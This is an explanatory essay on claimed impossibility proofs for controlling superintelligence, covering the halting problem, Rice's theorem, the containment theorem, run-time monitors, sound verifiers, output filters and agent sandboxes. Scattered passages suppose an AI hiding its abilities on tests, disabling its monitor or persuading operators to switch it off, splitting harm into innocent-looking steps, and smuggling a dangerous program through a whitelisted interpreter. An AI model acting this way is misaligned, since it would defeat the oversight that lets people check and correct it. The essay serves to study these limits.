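# Claimed proofs that superintelligent AI cannot be controlled

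## What is being claimed, and what would count as a proof?

Several computer scientists and philosophers argue that people could never control a superintelligent machine, however good their engineering became. Some start from the halting problem, a 1936 result about what computer programs can determine about other programs. Others start from the difficulty of predicting what a more intelligent agent will do, the limits of human understanding, a theorem about regulators from cybernetics (the study of feedback and control), or a dilemma that seems to arise whatever kind of control people choose. Much of the mathematics is old and correct, and the dispute is mostly over whether it applies to machines that anyone would build.

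### Superintelligence and the control problem

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. The definition does not require consciousness or any particular hardware, so a network of computers or cultured brain tissue could qualify. It excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they do things that no individual can, they perform worse than one person in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community.

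The control problem has no settled definition. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has written many of the impossibility arguments, collected more than thirty versions of it in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). One author wants machines that "will not do nasty things", while another asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy. A machine that ran the world kindly without consulting anyone would meet the first standard and fail the second, so a proof that one kind of control is impossible does not necessarily rule out the other. Most of the versions fit a broad definition, in which the control problem is how to keep a superintelligence acting as its makers or humanity want.

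Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats this as a principal-agent problem, like that of an employer whose employee has different interests. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, separates two such problems. A sponsor has to get developers to do what the sponsor wants, and the developers have to get their machine to do what they want. Bostrom divided the possible methods for the second problem into capability control, which limits what the machine can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. The table follows the version in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021).

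| Class | Method | What the makers do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Cut the machine off, physically or by restricting information |
| | Incentives | Make it depend on rewards that humans hand out |
| | Stunting | Run it on weaker hardware or poorer data |
| | Tripwires | Set triggers that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous |
| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Program in ethical rules, such as Asimov's laws of robotics |
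| | Domesticity | Teach it to stay within set limits |
| | Indirect normativity | Give it a procedure for finding better moral rules |
| | Augmentation | Add intelligence to a system that is already benign, such as a human brain |

Much of the literature on impossibility concerns containment, which means preventing a machine from acting on the world when it would do harm and allowing it to act otherwise. Containment is on the capability side of the table. A proof that every form of containment can fail would leave open whether someone could build a machine with no wish to escape. Many writers on the subject regard containment as a stopgap, partly because a contained machine may lose out to someone else's uncontained one, a point made in the reading group's summary.

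### Hard, impossible to guarantee, or impossible

Three claims in this literature are easy to confuse. The first is that control is hard, meaning that nobody knows how to achieve it and attempts may fail. The second is that control cannot be guaranteed, because no method can make its users certain in advance that the machine will behave. The third and strongest is that control is impossible, meaning that no superintelligence of any design would remain under control. Impossibility would rule out a guarantee, but control could still succeed without one, just as nearly all flights land safely even though no airline can guarantee that its next flight will.

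*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks arguments about AI risk into numbered premises, reconstructs an argument Yampolskiy made on a podcast. He concludes that the problem is "effectively unsolvable in the long run", like perpetual motion. His premises are that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, that no complex software has ever managed this, and that formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs, can approach certainty but never reach it. If all of this is true, it follows only that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. To conclude that the problem is unsolvable, Yampolskiy also needs the premise that anything less than a guarantee is a failure. He accepts this premise because an existential mistake allows no second try, and he writes that the best we can get is "safer AI", never AI that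 is 100% safe. But that premise is about how much risk is tolerable, and no theorem about computation could establish it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, noticed that he and his colleagues used the word "impossible" in two ways. In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that it can mean a "mathematical proof of impossibility conditional on specified axioms" or "I can't see any way to do that", and admits that he had only ever meant the second. His example of a real proof is that people understand gears well enough to prove that no arrangement of them, under known physics, will run forever. When people are confused about a subject, they learn little about it from failing to find a solution. Yudkowsky had ignored the problem of Friendly AI (his term for a superintelligence with goals that are good for people) because it looked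 impossible, but later came to think it was merely extremely difficult.

In an earlier passage, which Yampolskiy quotes at length, Yudkowsky also pointed out that an impossibility claim covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample refutes it. Calling Friendly AI impossible in theory is a claim about "every possible mind design", including human minds, and some humans are nice and wish they were nicer. In the same passage, he thought it more likely that the problem has a solution but nobody will find it in time.

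Yampolskiy accepts this challenge and says he means impossibility in the sense of proof. He grants that a program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable, so his claim concerns the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He also complains that no one has shown the control problem to be solvable, even in principle, although a research field assumes that it is. The complaint is fair, but the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't show that it is impossible.

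### From a theorem to a machine

Two terms from logic help in judging such proofs. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, so that the premises could not be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. A theorem of mathematics comes with a valid argument from axioms and definitions, and its subject is whatever those definitions describe: numbers, idealised computers, functions. Real machines come in only through an extra premise, here called the linking premise, which carries the theorem over to them. Stripped down, an impossibility argument from computer science runs like this:

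1. No algorithm decides, for every program, whether that program is safe.
2. To control a superintelligence, people would need an algorithm that decides, for every program, whether that program is safe.
3. So people cannot control a superintelligence.

The argument is valid, so if line 1 is a theorem for a suitable definition of "safe", whether the argument proves its conclusion depends on whether line 2 is true. Line 2 is not a mathematical claim, and checking the proof of line 1 does not show whether line 2 is true. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) builds this limit into its definition of an impossibility theorem, which shows that a problem cannot be solved "as described in the claim". The paper also reports that some of the theorems it surveys carry hidden assumptions that limit their use.

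### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The theorem behind line 1 requires a few definitions. A decision problem is a yes-or-no question, such as "is this number prime?", that can be asked about many inputs. An algorithm solves the problem if, for every input, it eventually stops and gives the right answer. The problem is decidable if such an algorithm exists and undecidable otherwise.

Alan Turing made the idea of an algorithm precise by describing an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine. It reads one symbol at a time from an endless tape. Depending on the symbol and its own internal state, it writes a symbol, moves one step left or right, and changes state. Computer scientists assume that Turing machines, though simple, can carry out any computation that any computer can. This assumption is called the Church-Turing thesis. A universal Turing machine can run all the others,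 as an ordinary laptop could if it had unlimited memory. Given a description of another machine and that machine's input, it produces the same result as that machine.

Some programs finish and some run forever. A program that counts upward from 1 until it passes 100 will stop, but one that counts until it reaches a negative number never will. The halting problem is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program stops. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves in a couple of lines that this problem is undecidable. The proof goes as follows in more detail.

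No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. To prove this, we number all the programs and suppose that there is an algorithm D which always stops and which, given a program's number *e* and an input *w*, correctly answers whether program *e* halts on *w*. We can then use D to write a new program, G. When G receives a number *n*, it runs D on the pair (*n*, *n*) to determine whether program *n* halts when its input is its own number. If D answers yes, G goes into an endless loop. If D answers no, G stops. G is itself a program, so it has a number, *g*. When G runs on *g*, it loops if D answers that it halts, and halts if D answers that it doesn't. D is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always correct.

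The program G contains a copy of the specific checker that fails on it. Another checker might classify G correctly, but it would fail on a different program built from that checker in the same way. The proof does not produce a single program on which every checker fails.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of this kind.

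One example from Alfonseca and colleagues is deciding whether a program accepts exactly one input, as a password checker does. For any program M and input *w*, we can write a program P that first runs M on *w*. If that run finishes, P accepts its own input if it is the word "swordfish" and rejects it otherwise. So P accepts exactly one input if M halts on *w*, and accepts nothing if M runs forever. A method that always determined whether a program accepts exactly one input would therefore solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether M halts on *w* for every M and *w*. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction. Most of the theorems about AI that rest on computability use it, with some harmful act in place of accepting the password.

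The theorem covers only properties of a Turing machine's behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that a structural property, such as having at most 100 internal states, lies outside the theorem and is decidable, since a checker can count the states. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore state the theorem too broadly when they apply it to "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine.

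### What undecidability leaves open

Undecidability rules out one algorithm that always stops and is right about every program. It does not rule out a right answer, or even a proof of the right answer, about a particular program. In this sense of the word a single machine can't be undecidable at all. For any one program, either the algorithm that prints "yes" whatever its input or the one that prints "no" is correct, and the difficulty lies in finding out which. (Logicians also call a statement undecidable when a given set of axioms neither proves nor refutes it. That is a separate notion, although some of the later arguments use both.)

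Finding out whether a particular program is safe can still be very hard. Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upward looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when he wrote in November 2026. Running the program can never show that it is safe, but a proof of the conjecture would.

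Loose wording can easily hide the difference between verifying every program and verifying a particular one. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a paper for teachers of computing, recommends telling students that Rice's theorem applies directly to attempts to verify "aligned" behaviour in AI, and that the guarantees can never be total. That is correct if "total" means covering every program that anyone could submit. It is false if it means that no system can ever come with a full proof of some behavioural property, because programmers have produced such proofs for particular programs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, insist on the word "arbitrary" for this reason. They accept that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but argue that engineers can build an unlimited number of provably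 aligned models by starting from parts proved to be aligned and combining them in ways that preserve alignment.

A standard way to state the same point uses verifiers, which are procedures that check whether a system has a stated property. A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that lacks the property, and complete if it approves every system that has it. (This sense of "sound" is unrelated to the one used for arguments.) Either is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. By Rice's theorem, no verifier that always reaches a verdict can be both sound and complete for a non-trivial property of behaviour over all programs.

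Programmers have dealt with this problem for decades. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) notes in passing that compiler designers responded with type systems and other conservative checks. A typical type checker will reject a program that adds a number to a word, even if the offending line is in a branch that never runs. It gives up completeness to keep soundness, and the programmer rewrites the line. Whether the makers of a superintelligence could do the same is a question about the linking premise. Alfonseca and colleagues think they could not. They argue that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change could not belong to the restricted classes of program that verification can handle.

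### The claimed proofs, 1993 to 2026

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge set out an early version of the case at a NASA symposium in March 1993. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that physical confinement or built-in rules could let people use superhuman machines safely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would eventually come up with advice that led to release, and that a machine with rules strict enough to be safe would lose out to less restricted rivals. Vinge offered no theorem and did not say "impossible", but *Impossibility theorems in AI*, an online list that Brcic keeps, traces the claim that superintelligence is unpredictable to him. The same list dates Yampolskiy's paper on unverifiability, the limits on checking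 proofs, software and intelligent agents, to 2017.

In January 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues published a theorem, derived from the halting problem, that containment is incomputable. In a survey from the same year, Brcic and Yampolskiy list dozens of impossibility results from AI and from older fields such as control theory and voting theory, and record whether each has a proof. They mark uncontainability as proven and unexplainability, the claim that some machine decisions have no explanation that is both accurate and comprehensible, as unproven. They describe the proof that superhuman AI is unpredictable as less than rigorous, and note a doubt about how to define "superhuman". For uncontrollability, Yampolskiy's own thesis, they write "under degenerate conditions".

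In May 2022 Yampolskiy's paper combined these arguments into a general case that the control problem has no solution, centred on a dilemma among four types of control. Melo and colleagues followed in August 2024 with their result about arbitrary models. During the same years, a different kind of argument circulated on internet forums, that machines able to maintain and replace their own parts would evolve out of human control. In June 2026 Gumbau Mezquita extended the argument from Rice's theorem to machines that rewrite themselves: no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. Pérez-Acle's theorem of November 2026 shows that if a machine must be able to check the evidence for each approval, no finite rulebook can approve all the safe programs and no others. Pérez-Acle added that he was not calling gatekeeping hopeless.

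## Does the halting problem show that superintelligence cannot be contained?

The best-known attempt to derive a result about AI from the halting problem is the containment theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues. The six researchers posted it online in 2016 and published a revised version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in January 2021. They begin with a situation that favours the humans, in which a superintelligence sits in a perfectly secure box and experts test it to decide whether to let it out. They ask whether the experts could ever be certain that it is harmless.

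### The harming problem

In the paper, a superintelligent machine is a computer that runs a program R. Its input D is the state of the world, and it acts on the world according to the output, R(D). To contain such a machine, people would need two functions:

- Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise.
- Control(R, D) calls Harm(R, D), blocks the run if the answer is TRUE and allows it if the answer is FALSE.

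Control depends on Harm, so the authors try to show that no algorithm can compute Harm for every R and D. They use a small program called HaltHarm. Its input is a Turing machine T together with an input I for that machine, and it has two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

HaltHarm reaches step 2 only if T halts on I. According to the paper, step 1 harms nobody because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. So HaltHarm harms humans if and only if T halts on I. Now suppose that some algorithm computes Harm for every program and every input. We could apply it to HaltHarm with the input (T, I) to find out whether T halts on I. This would work for every T and I, so it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The harming problem is therefore undecidable, which is the paper's Theorem 1.

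The proof is correct. It is a reduction like the one for password checkers, and it would work just as well if HarmHumans() printed a full stop. "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained: Lessons from Computability Theory" also claims that any solution to the harming problem must simulate R(D) in isolation. That is wrong, because people can sometimes learn what a program will do without running or simulating it, but the theorem doesn't depend on this claim.

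### A program that waited for the Riemann hypothesis

To see this, let T go through the whole numbers n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each n, T adds up the divisors of n and compares the total with H + e^H ln H, where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. T halts if the total is ever larger. At n = 12, for example, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and H + e^H ln H is about 28.3, so T moves on to 13.

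In 2002 the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias proved that the total stays within the bound for every n if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. HaltHarm with this T is therefore harmless if and only if the hypothesis is true.

For most of 2026, nobody knew whether T would halt. Anyone who ran the program would have seen it do arithmetic, and no number of harmless steps would have shown that it was safe. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Both the statement and the proof are correct, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later. So T never halts, and HaltHarm with this T will never harm anyone.

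Theorem 1 still holds, because Alpöge's proof covers only one T, and no single method works for every T. But someone deciding whether to run this one program would now have a complete answer.

Running a program can reveal that it is harmful, but often can't show that it is safe. Pérez-Acle ran his Goldbach program for a million steps, and it checked every even number up to 2,000,004 without doing anything forbidden. He also ran a program that looks for a counterexample to the false claim that every square is below one million, and it reached the forbidden action at step 1,001.

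### From every program to one machine

Theorem 1 concerns a checker that has to handle every program, but the makers of a superintelligence would want to check their own program. Alfonseca and colleagues connect the two with Assumption 2, which requires that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that D includes every possible input to that machine, and that the language of R contains at least one operation that harms humans. They infer that a superintelligent machine is "a (possibly identical) super-set of the Turing machines", and conclude in Corollary 3 that containment is incomputable.

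This is the argument's linking premise, but it doesn't establish the link, because a machine that can run every program is still a single program.

A more charitable reading is that a single program can be unpredictable across its inputs. HaltHarm is an example, since no algorithm can tell, for every pair (T, I), whether it will do harm. If a superintelligence worked like HaltHarm, running whatever T it came across and harming people once T halted, then no algorithm could pick out the states of the world in which it was dangerous. But HaltHarm is dangerous because of its second step. The proof relies on step 1 harming nobody, so the ability to run any T is harmless under its assumptions.

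A program can satisfy Assumption 2 and be provably safe. One example is an interpreter that runs any program it receives, one instruction at a time, but skips every call to HarmHumans(). The interpreter can simulate a universal Turing machine, and its language contains a harmful operation, yet it never harms anyone on any input. This is an ordinary construction, and Pérez-Acle uses interpreters that skip some operations of the code they run in his own proofs. So Assumption 2 does not imply that a given superintelligence is impossible to check. If Corollary 3 is only about all programs taken together, it follows from Theorem 1 without Assumption 2 and is not specific to superintelligence.

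Yampolskiy, who shares the authors' pessimism, pointed out this limit early, writing in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that they set out to prove the containment problem unsolvable "and do so, but only for arbitrary programs".

### The response from Cambridge

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, made the same objection at more length in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The response traces the core of the argument back to Rice and points out that a program which prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers routinely predict some consequences of running a specific piece of code, and they can write the code to make this easier.

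CSER responds to Assumption 2 by arguing that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary and a capable machine would mostly run programs that were likely to finish and to help. This is reasonable, but the restriction is not necessary for safety. As the interpreter shows, a machine could run any subroutine and still be safe, provided that nothing the subroutine does can lead to a harmful act.

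That proviso is hard for a useful machine to meet. A machine in charge of the response to an epidemic would run simulations and act on the results, so whether it ever did something terrible could depend on a computation whose outcome nobody can foresee. Its makers could limit which actions any result can trigger, but tighter limits would also reduce what the machine can do.

CSER also says that it takes "deliberate effort" to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs for a simple model computer, and about 1.6% of them performed the forbidden action, typically within the first six steps. Among the programs whose behaviour he could settle, a test that ran each one for 128 steps missed no violations. But he could also defeat any checker that was faster than running the program, using a program that does the opposite of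 what the checker predicts, like G in the proof about halting.

Random programs look nothing like an AI system, so the 1.6% figure is weak evidence about real machines. The contrast between the two experiments matters more because it suggests that hard cases are rare when nobody is looking for them but easy to produce on purpose. A superintelligence that wrote its own code might have a reason to produce them. CSER's argument is therefore more reassuring about code that people write than about code that a hostile machine writes, though people could still refuse to run any code they couldn't verify.

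Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the appeal to verification by arguing that restricted programs could not deal with problems like epidemics. They acknowledged that verification works for train scheduling, but said that a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation), have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input.

The point about languages is weak. Programmers write operating systems in Turing-complete languages, and an operating system runs whatever programs its users install, but formal verification has succeeded there too, as CSER notes. The point about the world is much better. A proof that a machine acting on the whole world will not harm people would require formal descriptions of the world and of harm, and nobody has either. Verification on that scale may be out of reach for a long time, but this is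 a judgement about engineering and about which machines would be worth building, and Theorem 1 does not support it. CSER would probably accept much of that judgement, since its response ends by calling the unintended consequences of complex programs a "great potential source of risk".

### Busy beavers

Alfonseca and colleagues convey how hard containment would be in practice by comparing it with a puzzle that the mathematician Tibor Radó described in 1962. The puzzle involves all the Turing machines that have n internal states and use only two symbols, blank and nonblank. Each machine starts on a blank tape. Some run forever, and among those that halt, the one that leaves the most nonblank symbols is called the busy beaver for n.

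No algorithm can identify the busy beavers for every n. When the paper came out, even the five-state case was open. The best machine then known, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found in 1989, leaves 4,098 marks and halts after 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other machines appeared to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. The paper calls it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence, with an arbitrarily large number of states, would be even harder to inspect.

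In 2024 an online collaboration proved that the 1989 machine runs longest of all the five-state machines that halt on a blank tape, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. To find out whether any one of the roughly 17 trillion five-state machines halts on a blank tape, we can now run it for 47,176,870 steps. If it is still running then, it will never halt. This part of the halting problem is therefore solved, although the problem is undecidable in general.

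The six-state case is much harder. In June 2024 researchers found a six-state machine, now called Antihydra. Whether it halts depends on a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, a long-unsolved question about sequences of whole numbers. The record for six states, set in June 2025, is more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 marks. Here 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. The value of that tower is the height of a second tower, whose value is the height of a third. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) explains that nobody could physically write out the result in standard notation.

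Antihydra supports the authors' argument in one respect, because it shows that a tiny program can contain a mathematical problem nobody knows how to solve. But a machine's number of states is a poor measure of how hard it is to understand. A machine with a million states that writes one mark and halts is easier to understand than Antihydra. Mathematicians looking for the busy beaver with n states have to determine whether every machine of that size halts, however hard it is to analyze, whereas the makers of a superintelligence could try to build a machine they understand.

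The 2021 version of the paper adds a remark to the 2016 version: the busy beaver problem may be decidable for any given n, although the algorithms needed become more complex without limit as n grows. This is right and weakens the comparison, because nobody needs a single method that works for every size.

### Would we recognise a superintelligence?

Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is superintelligent, because "display superintelligence" is a non-trivial property. They infer that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived".

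The theorem rules out such an algorithm, but people don't usually judge ability by reading code. They set tasks and look at the results, as they did when machines began to beat the world's best chess players. If a machine outperformed the best human minds in one field after another, that would be strong evidence of superintelligence, and people could collect it in a finite time.

Tests are better at showing that a machine has an ability than that it lacks one, because a machine that does poorly may be hiding what it can do. People could therefore fail to notice a superintelligence that didn't want to be noticed. This danger is real, but it comes from the possibility of deception, not from Rice's theorem.

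### Blocking all harm and allowing everything else

The paper's definition of containment requires a controller to block the machine when there is "a reason to predict" that it will harm humans, and to let it act otherwise. Theorem 1 depends on imposing both requirements. Either one is easy to meet alone, as with soundness and completeness in a verifier.

The definition also changes when it is written as an algorithm. Whether a controller has a reason to predict harm depends on the evidence, but Control(R, D) has to block R if and only if R would do harm, whether or not anyone has evidence of it. The undecidability result is about this much stricter requirement.

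Some existing controllers keep out harmful programs without having to allow every harmless one. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is the eBPF verifier, which protects the core of an operating system by admitting only the extension programs it can prove safe. It therefore rejects some that would have done no damage. More generally, he points out that a controller doesn't have to classify every program. It must admit the required programs and reject the forbidden ones, but it can either admit or reject the other harmless ones. For a superintelligence, the question would be whether any program that passed such a check could do the work people wanted from it. Blocking every program would be safe but useless, and Alfonseca and colleagues are right that isolating a superintelligence completely would mean giving up its benefits.

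Alfonseca and colleagues made an important concession between the 2016 and 2021 versions of their paper, weakening their claim from containment is impossible to containment cannot be guaranteed. In the 2016 abstract, they wrote that "such containment" was impossible in principle, and in 2021 they changed this to "total containment". They also added that people have made progress on other incomputable problems by accepting approximate solutions, and that in the best case we would face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful.

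Even the concession is more pessimistic than the theorem requires. Undecidability doesn't force a checker to approve any harmful programs. A sound verifier errs only by rejecting harmless ones, as long as its proofs correctly describe the machine and the harm. Computability theory has no bearing on whether a small rate of dangerous errors would be tolerable. The paper itself says that the theory cannot establish whether a superintelligence would be safe in practice.

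### How the press told it

Little of this reached the public. Motherboard (2016), covering the first version, reported that a superintelligent AI "will be impossible to contain", and called the paper's own word, "incomputable", perhaps even more damning. The article did include the good objection that people may be able to make an algorithm behave properly from the start, even if another algorithm can't predict what it will do. Manuel Alfonseca, the lead author, was not persuaded. He told the reporter he believed that, if superintelligent AI were possible, nobody could feasibly make sure that it would never harm humans, which goes well beyond the theorem.

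The Max Planck Society, which employed two of the authors, publicised the 2021 version in a press release titled *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. The release said the team had shown control to be "fundamentally impossible". Further down, it gave the actual result, that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world, but it did not mention the error rate.

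The news site ScienceAlert ran a similar story in September 2022. The journalist David Nield wrote that we can't be "absolutely sure either way" whether a program written to stop AI from harming humans will reach a conclusion, "which means it's not containable" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2022). But people can be sure about many programs, including some that they design so that they can be sure. And not being absolutely sure that something will be contained does not mean that it won't be.

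In the press release, Iyad Rahwan, another co-author, said that the containment algorithm might get stuck, and that its users "would not know whether the containment algorithm is still analyzing the threat" or has stopped to contain it. This can happen to a checker that has to predict everything a program will do before the program starts, but a controller doesn't have to work that way.

### Stopping the harmful step

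Suppose the controller lets HaltHarm run and inspects each instruction just before the machine carries it out, instead of predicting what the program will do. Security engineers call this a run-time monitor. If T never halts, HaltHarm never reaches HarmHumans(), and the monitor never has to intervene. If T halts after a billion years, the monitor detects that the next instruction is HarmHumans() and stops the program. No one is harmed in either case, even though no one knew in advance whether T would halt.

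The monitor works for every program in the paper's model. It lets harmless programs run in full and stops a harmful one at the first call to HarmHumans(). This is what people want from containment. Theorem 1 rules out a perfect forecast of harm, so the monitor cannot compute Harm(R, D), but it doesn't need to because it can stop a program at the last moment.

Around 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that monitors of this kind can enforce a rule, such as "Never open the safe", only if every violation happens at a definite step that the monitor can recognise. Pérez-Acle reports that Schneider, Kevin Hamlen and Greg Morrisett later found that checking a program before it runs can enforce exactly the decidable policies, while monitors can enforce only policies whose violations an algorithm can eventually detect. Whether a program will ever call HarmHumans() is undecidable in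 advance, but a monitor can enforce a ban on the call because it can detect the call when it happens.

Some rules have no such step. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm "through inaction", and a monitor can't detect a failure to act if the machine may still act later. A machine in charge of vaccine deliveries might never send the next shipment, but at every moment it could still be about to send it. A deadline would make the failure detectable, but a monitor that can only stop the machine could not make it deliver the vaccine.

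The objection also relies on the paper's model treating harm as a single labelled operation. Pérez-Acle uses the same simplification and admits that his forbidden operation is "a specified event, not a model of harm". Real harm is seldom so easy to identify. A machine might order chemicals from one supplier and equipment from another, then give a technician some plausible advice, and no single step would look harmful until it was too late to intervene. A superintelligence might also disable the monitor or persuade its operators to switch it off. These are good reasons to doubt that monitoring would contain a superintelligence, but they do not depend on the halting problem being undecidable.

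## Do later theorems about verification close the gaps?

The containment theorem covers all programs at once, so it leaves open whether people can check a particular machine they plan to build. Since 2024, some authors have argued that engineers can make a machine checkable by restricting its design, and others that such restrictions either fail or make the machine no longer general.

### Machines built to be checked

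Melo and colleagues take the optimistic side in a 2024 preprint, which *Scientific Reports* published in 2025 under a bolder title, "Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment". They assume that a judge already exists, meaning a program that takes a model's input and output and decides whether the output is acceptable. No algorithm can determine, for every model, whether the judge would approve all of that model's outputs, but engineers can build a system whose outputs the judge always approves.

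The simplest way is to add a filter. The judge inspects the model's output, and if the judge rejects it, the system instead returns a stock answer that the judge accepts, such as a refusal. This works without anyone understanding the model, but both the model and the judge must finish running, so Melo and colleagues cut the model off after a set number of steps. Operators of language models already do this when a model fails to end its reply.

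The paper wrongly claims that a system which always halts also has decidable alignment. Take a program that, on input n, runs some Turing machine T for n steps, does harm if T has halted by then, and otherwise stops. This program always halts, but it is harmless on every input if and only if T never halts. The paper's own example is decidable because its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, so a checker could in principle try all 2^L of them. The filter doesn't depend on the mistaken claim because it inspects only one output at a time.

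The filter is only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge would be the main difficulty in practice. They also point out that a guarantee about single outputs no longer holds when a language model runs in a loop as an agent, because a series of acceptable outputs can have an unacceptable result. Similarly, in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) report that agents which are provably safe on their own can behave unsafely as a group. So engineers who build a machine from safe parts also have to prove that the way they combine them is safe.

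### What a sound checker gives up

A filter checks a program's outputs as they appear, but a verifier must decide whether to approve the program before it runs. Its approvals can be reliable even if it fails to approve some safe programs.

Suppose we want to accept only programs that always halt. A checker can read the code and accept a program if no routine calls itself, directly or through others, and every loop has the form "repeat k times", with k fixed before the loop begins. Every program that passes must halt, because each loop runs a finite number of times. The checker accepts infinitely many programs without running them.

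The checker also rejects some programs that halt. Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides both a and b replaces the pair (a, b) with b and the remainder of a divided by b, and repeats this until the second number is 0. From (48, 18) it goes to (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), so the answer is 6. The checker rejects the usual program for this method because its loop has no fixed number of repetitions. But the second number falls by at least 1 each time, so b repetitions are always enough. The programmer can instead write "repeat b times, doing nothing once the second number is 0", and the checker will accept that version.

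Pérez-Acle measured how many safe machines a very crude check rejects, using toy machines with a handful of states. The check accepts a machine only if its description contains no forbidden action. It never accepted an unsafe machine, but the share of safe machines it accepted fell from 71.9% with three states to 47.3% with five. The safe machines it rejected all contained a forbidden action that they never reached.

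Better checkers miss fewer safe programs, but Pérez-Acle's theorem on rulebooks shows that every sound checker misses some. For any sound checker, one can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety. If it finds one that the checker accepts, it opens a safe, which is the forbidden action. Accepting a certificate would therefore mean approving an unsafe program, which a sound checker never does. So the search never succeeds and the safe stays shut, which makes the program safe even though the checker can't certify it. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers. Each was about 940 characters longer than its checker, and none opened the safe in 100,000 steps.

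These programs have no practical use. Anyone who knows that the checker is sound can use the argument just given to prove them safe, so a second checker could accept them. But the second checker would fail to accept other safe programs, built from its own code.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) uses constructions of this kind to argue more broadly that a system that never makes a false claim, and is trusted never to make one, must fail on some problems that people can solve easily. For example, we can write a program that asks the system whether the program will halt, does the opposite of any definite answer, and halts if the system declines to answer. A system that is never wrong has to decline, and a person who trusts it can work out that the program halts. This is a real limit, but people have it too. Someone asked "Will your answer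 to this question be no?" cannot correctly answer yes or no, although a bystander can correctly say whether that person will answer no.

The rulebook theorem has a more practical side, because some rules are harder to check than others. Pérez-Acle compares three:

- **Never open the safe.** Running the program will confirm any violation, but no procedure can confirm compliance in every case.
- **Publish the same report whichever of two secret memos the program has read.** Here neither side is always confirmable. Two reports that agree so far may differ later, and one that seems to have stopped short may only be slow.
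- **Answer every customer eventually.** Again neither side is always confirmable, since a customer who has waited a year may still get an answer.

He advises rule writers to require a visible action from a program, such as calling an audit routine before it changes any file. A finite record can establish that the program took such an action. The advice is sensible for file access, but it doesn't help much with the control problem, where people care most that the machine never does certain things.

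Franco and Gershenson apply the theory to today's agents, which they model as a language model that repeatedly sends programs to a computer to run and receives the results. They call a program dangerous if it computes the same thing as any dangerous program, known or unknown. No filter can block all such programs and let through all the others. A finite blacklist fails because infinitely many programs compute the same thing as any dangerous one. A whitelist of approved tools fails if it includes an interpreter, because the agent can pass the interpreter a dangerous program as data.

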